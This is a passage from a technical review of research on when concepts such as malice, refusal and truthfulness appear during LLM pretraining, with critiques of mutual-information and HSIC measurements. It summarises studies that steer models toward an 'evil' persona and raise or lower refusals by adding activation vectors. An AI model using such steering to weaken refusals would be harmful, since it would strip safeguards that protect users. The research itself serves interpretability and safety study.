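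The typical length of an activation changes a lot during pretraining, so the same α can have a small effect at one checkpoint and a very large one at another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore set the length of the added vector to a fixed fraction of the average activation length in the model they were steering.

Vectors worked from about 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens. The traits may have emerged earlier, since the method needs a model that already writes coherent sentences. The evil vector was near full strength almost as soon as it worked, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the final chat model, though later ones generally had more effect.

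The earliest vectors point in a rather different direction from those at the end of pretraining. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is only about 0.3. That corresponds to an angle of more than 70 degrees, but the similarity is still far higher than two random vectors would have in a space with thousands of dimensions. When an early vector is added to the model, its component along the later direction is about 30% of its length. This can be enough to steer the model if the vector is long, and for the evil trait, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added one 55% as long as the chat model's average activation.

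To check whether any strong push would have the same effect, the researchers also tested random vectors and vectors made from the same texts with shuffled labels. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect of these controls. However, the controls used pretraining checkpoints, so they are weaker evidence about transfer to the chat model.

Different vectors can also steer a model toward the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three steered the model, with average gains of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, but the similarity between any two was below 0.5.

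The result partly held for Apertus 8B, whose first public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through training. Its early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still steered the chat version. Vectors for evil had almost no effect on the chat version if they came from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens.

### Later dates for emotions and harmfulness

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found that steering becomes possible much later. They lightly fine-tuned a series of checkpoints of CrystalCoder, another LLM360 model, and steered each with its own vectors. Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of training, although the model could already express anger when prompted. Steering toward sadness, surprise and disgust began to work later still, and the effects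 remained weak. The study used one fixed steering strength throughout, so changes in the length of the activations could explain part of the delay.

Maruyama and Pace, who ran the harmful-prompt probes on Olmo 3 described earlier, also used their directions to steer its final chat model. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to produce incoherent text, and rescaling them didn't give reliable control. From around step 100,000, directions had modest, predictable effects. Directions from after pretraining had much stronger effects, and even small amounts of steering increased refusals sharply. Steering in the opposite direction reduced refusals only slightly.

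Step 100,000 is about 420 billion tokens into Olmo 3's training, some 30 times later than the first persona vectors. The gap may be smaller than that, because Maruyama and Pace steered with directions from only six checkpoints. The two groups also extracted their vectors differently. Persona vectors come from comparing texts that the model wrote about the same situations, after filtering out failures. The harmfulness directions come from comparing prompts from two unrelated datasets, so early in training they probably mostly capture differences in wording and format. Adding such directions to a chat model would disturb it without making a request seem any more harmful.

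The outcomes, malice and refusal, also differ. A judge can detect malice in almost any text, and pretraining data contains many malicious characters. Models mostly learn to refuse requests after pretraining, and Maruyama and Pace note that models appear to represent refusal separately from harmfulness.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted one refusal direction from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and another from its chat version. The chat model refused 100% of harmless requests when they added its own direction, but only 8% when they added the pretrained model's. The pretrained model's direction worked far better on Tulu 3 SFT, a separate fine-tuned version of the same pretrained model, where it produced refusals 85% of the time. How well a pretrained model's refusal direction transfers therefore seems to depend on the training that follows.

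Truthfulness behaved quite differently. Du and colleagues computed truth directions from simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and used them to flip the model's verdict between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, the pretrained model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 on the chat model across six datasets, and the chat model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88. That fits the near tie between the two truthfulness vectors in AmberChat. The test is easy, though, because Du and colleagues took the activations just before the model output its verdict. Their direction may therefore partly encode the word "TRUE", which would carry over to the chat model even if the representation of truth did not.

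## Measuring mutual information during pretraining

A linear probe can only find a concept that the model represents along a single direction. For their third experiment, Qian and colleagues measured mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, from the first steps of Amber's pretraining. They found two phases, which they call fitting and compression after an older theory of how neural networks learn. Other researchers had already disputed much of that theory.

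### The information bottleneck

The mutual information between two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For variables A and B, it is

I(A,B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum runs over every pair of values. It is zero when the variables are independent. A balanced yes-or-no label holds one bit, and an activation that settles the label carries that whole bit. An activation that only supports a guess that is right 80% of the time carries about 0.28 bits. Units don't matter: multiplying every activation by ten leaves the mutual information unchanged, because anyone could divide by ten again.

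According to the information-bottleneck idea, a good internal representation T keeps what the input X reveals about the label Y and drops the rest. A network that recognizes cats should keep the ears and can forget the wallpaper. Formally, the best T minimizes

I(X,T) − β I(T,Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit about the input.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked how much information each layer held about the input and the label while training very small networks. Each input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 possible inputs, and no layer had more than 12 units. They estimated the information by sorting each unit's output into 30 bins and counting. The layers first gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer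 compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed this loss was largely why deep networks cope well with new data instead of just memorizing their training examples.

### Objections to the compression phase

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result and then replaced the networks' tanh function with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The compression disappeared from the ReLU layers. Tanh squeezes each unit's output into the range from −1 to 1. As the weights grow during training, nearly all outputs land in the two outermost bins, so the binned output carries only about one bit of information. Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks handled new data well without compressing, while others compressed but handled it badly.

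Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic problem in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. If a network contains no randomness and gives every input a different activation, the activation always identifies the input. For 1,000 distinct sentences, I(X,T) would then be log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, throughout training, so any measured fall must come from the estimation method. They showed that the binned estimates were tracking clustering, as activations for inputs with the same label moved closer together.

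They then added noise inside the network, which makes the mutual information meaningful, and did find compression in some cases. But a version with constrained weights barely compressed and was slightly more accurate on new data, at 98% compared with 97%.

Goldfeld and colleagues built a small example in which leaky ReLU, a function similar to ReLU, does produce compression. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists further reports of compression, including one in VGG16, a much larger image classifier. So compression can happen in realistic networks, but one can't assume that a falling mutual information estimate means lost information, or that losing information makes a network better.

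### From probe accuracy to information

Qian and colleagues give a different reason for using mutual information, citing a theorem from Choi, Jung and Watanabe's *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023). A probe usually assigns each label a probability. Its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the correct label. Subtracting this loss from the label's total information gives an estimate of I(T,Y). An imperfect probe has a higher loss, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true value.

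Choi and colleagues proved that the probe's accuracy limits this estimate. For a balanced yes-or-no label, accuracy *a* and smallest probability ε given to a correct label, their result reduces to

(1−a) log₂(2ε) < estimate < a, in bits.

This bound is very loose. At 80% accuracy with ε = 0.01, the estimate could be anywhere between −1.1 and 0.8 bits. Choi and colleagues also call it loose, although accuracy was a useful stand-in for information in their tests on a speech model.

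The theorem also concerns the probe's own estimate, whereas Qian and colleagues then used an unrelated estimator. They could have stayed closer to the theorem by using the losses of the probes they had already trained, which would have given a lower bound, in bits, on the label information at every layer and checkpoint.

### The design and the two-phase result

Qian and colleagues take X to be the last token's activation at the first layer, T its activation at a later layer, and Y the label, such as true or false. Mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of numbers, so they replace it with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC. For *n* texts, it is

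HSIC(X,T) = tr(K_X H K_T H) / (n−1)².

K_X is a table of how similar each pair of texts is at the first layer, and K_T is the same table for the later layer. Multiplying by H subtracts averages from the tables, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. HSIC is high when pairs of texts that are similar at one layer tend to be similar at the other. For I(T,Y), a table of similarities between labels takes the place of K_X. The similarity of two activations is

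k(x,x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The kernel width σ sets how quickly it falls. Qian and colleagues chose σ by a grid search between 50 and 400, without specifying what they were optimizing.

The researchers began with Amber's public checkpoints, where I(T,X) only fell. This contradicted the two-phase pattern, so they suspected they were missing something before the first checkpoint. They restarted pretraining from random weights on the first chunk of data, saved the model more often, and found that I(T,X) rose during this early period. In the combined results, I(T,X) rises and then falls, while I(T,Y) keeps rising. The pattern appears on all five datasets, though I(T,Y) fluctuates on ToxiGen, perhaps because of instability in pretraining.

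The retrained stretch is about 0.28% of training. Looking there was reasonable, but the whole fitting phase comes from a second training run, which Qian and colleagues joined to the original one. Unless they reproduced the original random weights, the two parts of each curve come from different models.

The timing doesn't fit the original theory well either. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw compression begin once the training error had become small. After 0.28% of its pretraining, Amber still had most of its learning to do, and its scores on HellaSwag and ARC kept rising for the rest of the run. All of the gain in probe accuracy across the public checkpoints also falls within the supposed compression phase.

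In the standard account, as *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes it, label information, I(T,Y), stays roughly constant during compression, but in Amber it keeps rising. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because Y normally stands for what the network is learning to predict. Amber was learning to predict the next token and was never given the trustworthiness labels, so the theory gives no particular reason for it to keep information about them while discarding the rest.

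### How the scale of the activations affects HSIC

Unlike mutual information, HSIC with a fixed σ changes when someone multiplies all the activations by ten. The effect is easiest to see with only two texts, for which the formula reduces to

HSIC(X,T) = (1 − k_X)(1 − k_T).

With σ at 50 and the first-layer activations fixed, k_T is 0.98 if the two later activations are 10 apart and 0.14 if they are 100 apart. The factor 1 − k_T rises from about 0.02 to 0.86, so HSIC grows about 44-fold. The mutual information doesn't change, because the later layer distinguishes the two texts perfectly in both cases. A wider kernel makes this discrepancy worse. At σ = 400, the same change in distance multiplies HSIC by almost 100.

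Changes of scale could also produce the second phase. Suppose the two texts start 50 apart at both layers, and after more training they are 100 apart at the later layer but only 25 apart at the first layer. With σ at 50, HSIC between the layers falls from 0.15 to 0.10, while HSIC between the later layer and the label more than doubles. The model has neither lost nor gained information about the two texts, but these changes look like compression of the input and a gain in information about the label.

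This matters most at the start of training. Qian and colleagues report that both quantities are near zero in the untrained model, and explain that it "fails to preserve the relevant information". But each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a later activation in an untrained model still contains the first-layer activation, and the two should be strongly related.

A more likely explanation is that the activations start out tiny. Developers often initialize a model with random numbers whose standard deviation is about 0.02. Two random vectors of 4,096 such numbers are about 1.8 apart, and at σ = 50 their similarity is 0.999. All texts then look almost identical, so HSIC is close to zero whatever the activations contain. HSIC rises as the activations grow, which could account for much of the fitting phase.

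A change in the scale of Amber's activations remains a possible confound, because nobody has published the distances between them at these checkpoints. The work on persona vectors showed that the length of activations changed a lot during Olmo 3's pretraining. Qian and colleagues don't mention normalizing the activations or refitting σ at each checkpoint, and the instructions for their released code don't cover this experiment. Agreement across the five datasets doesn't do much to rule out the confound, since a change in scale would probably affect all five.

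Qian and colleagues took the idea of using HSIC from *The HSIC Bottleneck* (Ma, Lewis and Kleijn, 2019), which used it to train networks. Ma and colleagues warn that HSIC has no interpretation in bits, and that the kernel distinguishes points poorly when they are very close together or very far apart relative to σ. They used a normalized version of HSIC, but found that its results still depended somewhat on σ. They also mention the common remedy of basing σ on the median distance between the data points. Setting σ this way separately for each layer and checkpoint would cancel any overall change of scale.

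Researchers still use the estimator for language models. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) applies the same formula to models that reason step by step, and *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a version with a calibrated kernel width.

### Whether the first-layer activation represents the input

The choice of X would be a problem even with a perfect estimator. Qian and colleagues use the first layer to stand for the original text because, they argue, it contains more information than later layers. That is true of a simple chain, in which each layer sees only the output of the one before. It is also true of a transformer when the activations of all the tokens are taken together, but not when the last token is taken alone.

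At the first layer, attention has passed information from the rest of the sentence to the last token only once. If the sentence ends in a full stop, its first-layer activation is mostly the vector for a full stop plus a blend of the earlier words' vectors. At each later layer, attention can add more information from the other tokens, including what earlier layers computed about them. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", the activation at the full stop might come to reflect how the city relates to the country, which a single blend of word vectors would represent poorly.

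A fall in I(T,X) could therefore mean that the later activation carries less information about the final token and more about the sentence as a whole. The model would then be collecting information about its input at that position rather than discarding it. Comparing T with the activations of all the tokens, or with the text itself, would help show which is happening.

### Later measurements in OLMo and Pythia

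Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, found much better evidence for two phases in a language model. They write that nobody had looked for the phases in transformers before, although Qian and colleagues had. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through checkpoints of OLMo 2 and took X to be the current token, or a short sequence ending in it, and Y to be the text that follows. These definitions are closer to the original theory, because the model learns to predict the text that follows.

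The estimator first scales every activation to length 1, which removes the problem of growing activations. It then compares each activation with a set of random directions and assigns it partly to each, with more weight on the closer ones. The spread of these assignments gives an entropy. Subtracting the average entropy for a given input token from this total gives the information about the input. The same calculation with the following tokens gives the information about the output.

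In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, information about both the input and the output first rose. Then the models lost information about the input, and the ratio of output to input information moved towards its theoretical limit of 1. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this shift came roughly when the prediction loss began to level off, as the theory would suggest. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the limit. When Conklin and colleagues used sequences of three or four tokens instead of single ones, output information also fell in the second phase. They suspect this is because preceding and following text are so alike that a model can't easily compress one without the other.

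None of this involves truth, toxicity or the other concepts. Conklin and colleagues came closest when they measured how much information a model's activations contain about whether people preferred or rejected an answer. Across 47 released models, this amount had a correlation of 0.76 with average benchmark scores. But the study compared finished models, so it can't show when preference information appears during pretraining, and people can prefer an answer for many reasons besides its trustworthiness.

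Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured something else again: how many dimensions the activations effectively use. They collected the last token's activation for many web texts and calculated the share of the total variance, *pᵢ*, along each principal direction. The effective number of dimensions is

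exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

This measure is 2 when two directions share the variance equally, and about 1.06 when one of them has 99% of it. It depends only on the shares, so it also ignores overall scale.

Li and colleagues found three phases in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. The activations first collapsed onto a few directions while the learning rate was still increasing. They then spread out, using two to three times as many dimensions, and the models' predictions matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data more closely. Finally, the variance concentrated in fewer directions again, and the models got better at questions that depend on longer context. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

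The last two phases resemble fitting and compression, but a model can use fewer dimensions without losing information. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the ten directions with the most variance from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell only from 0.896 to 0.893. When they kept only those ten directions, it fell to 0.202. Most of what the model needed was therefore in directions with less variance. Measures based on overall distances, such as HSIC, are less sensitive to those directions. Li and colleagues used no trustworthiness labels, so their phases can't show whether a model keeps information about truth or toxicity as its activations contract.
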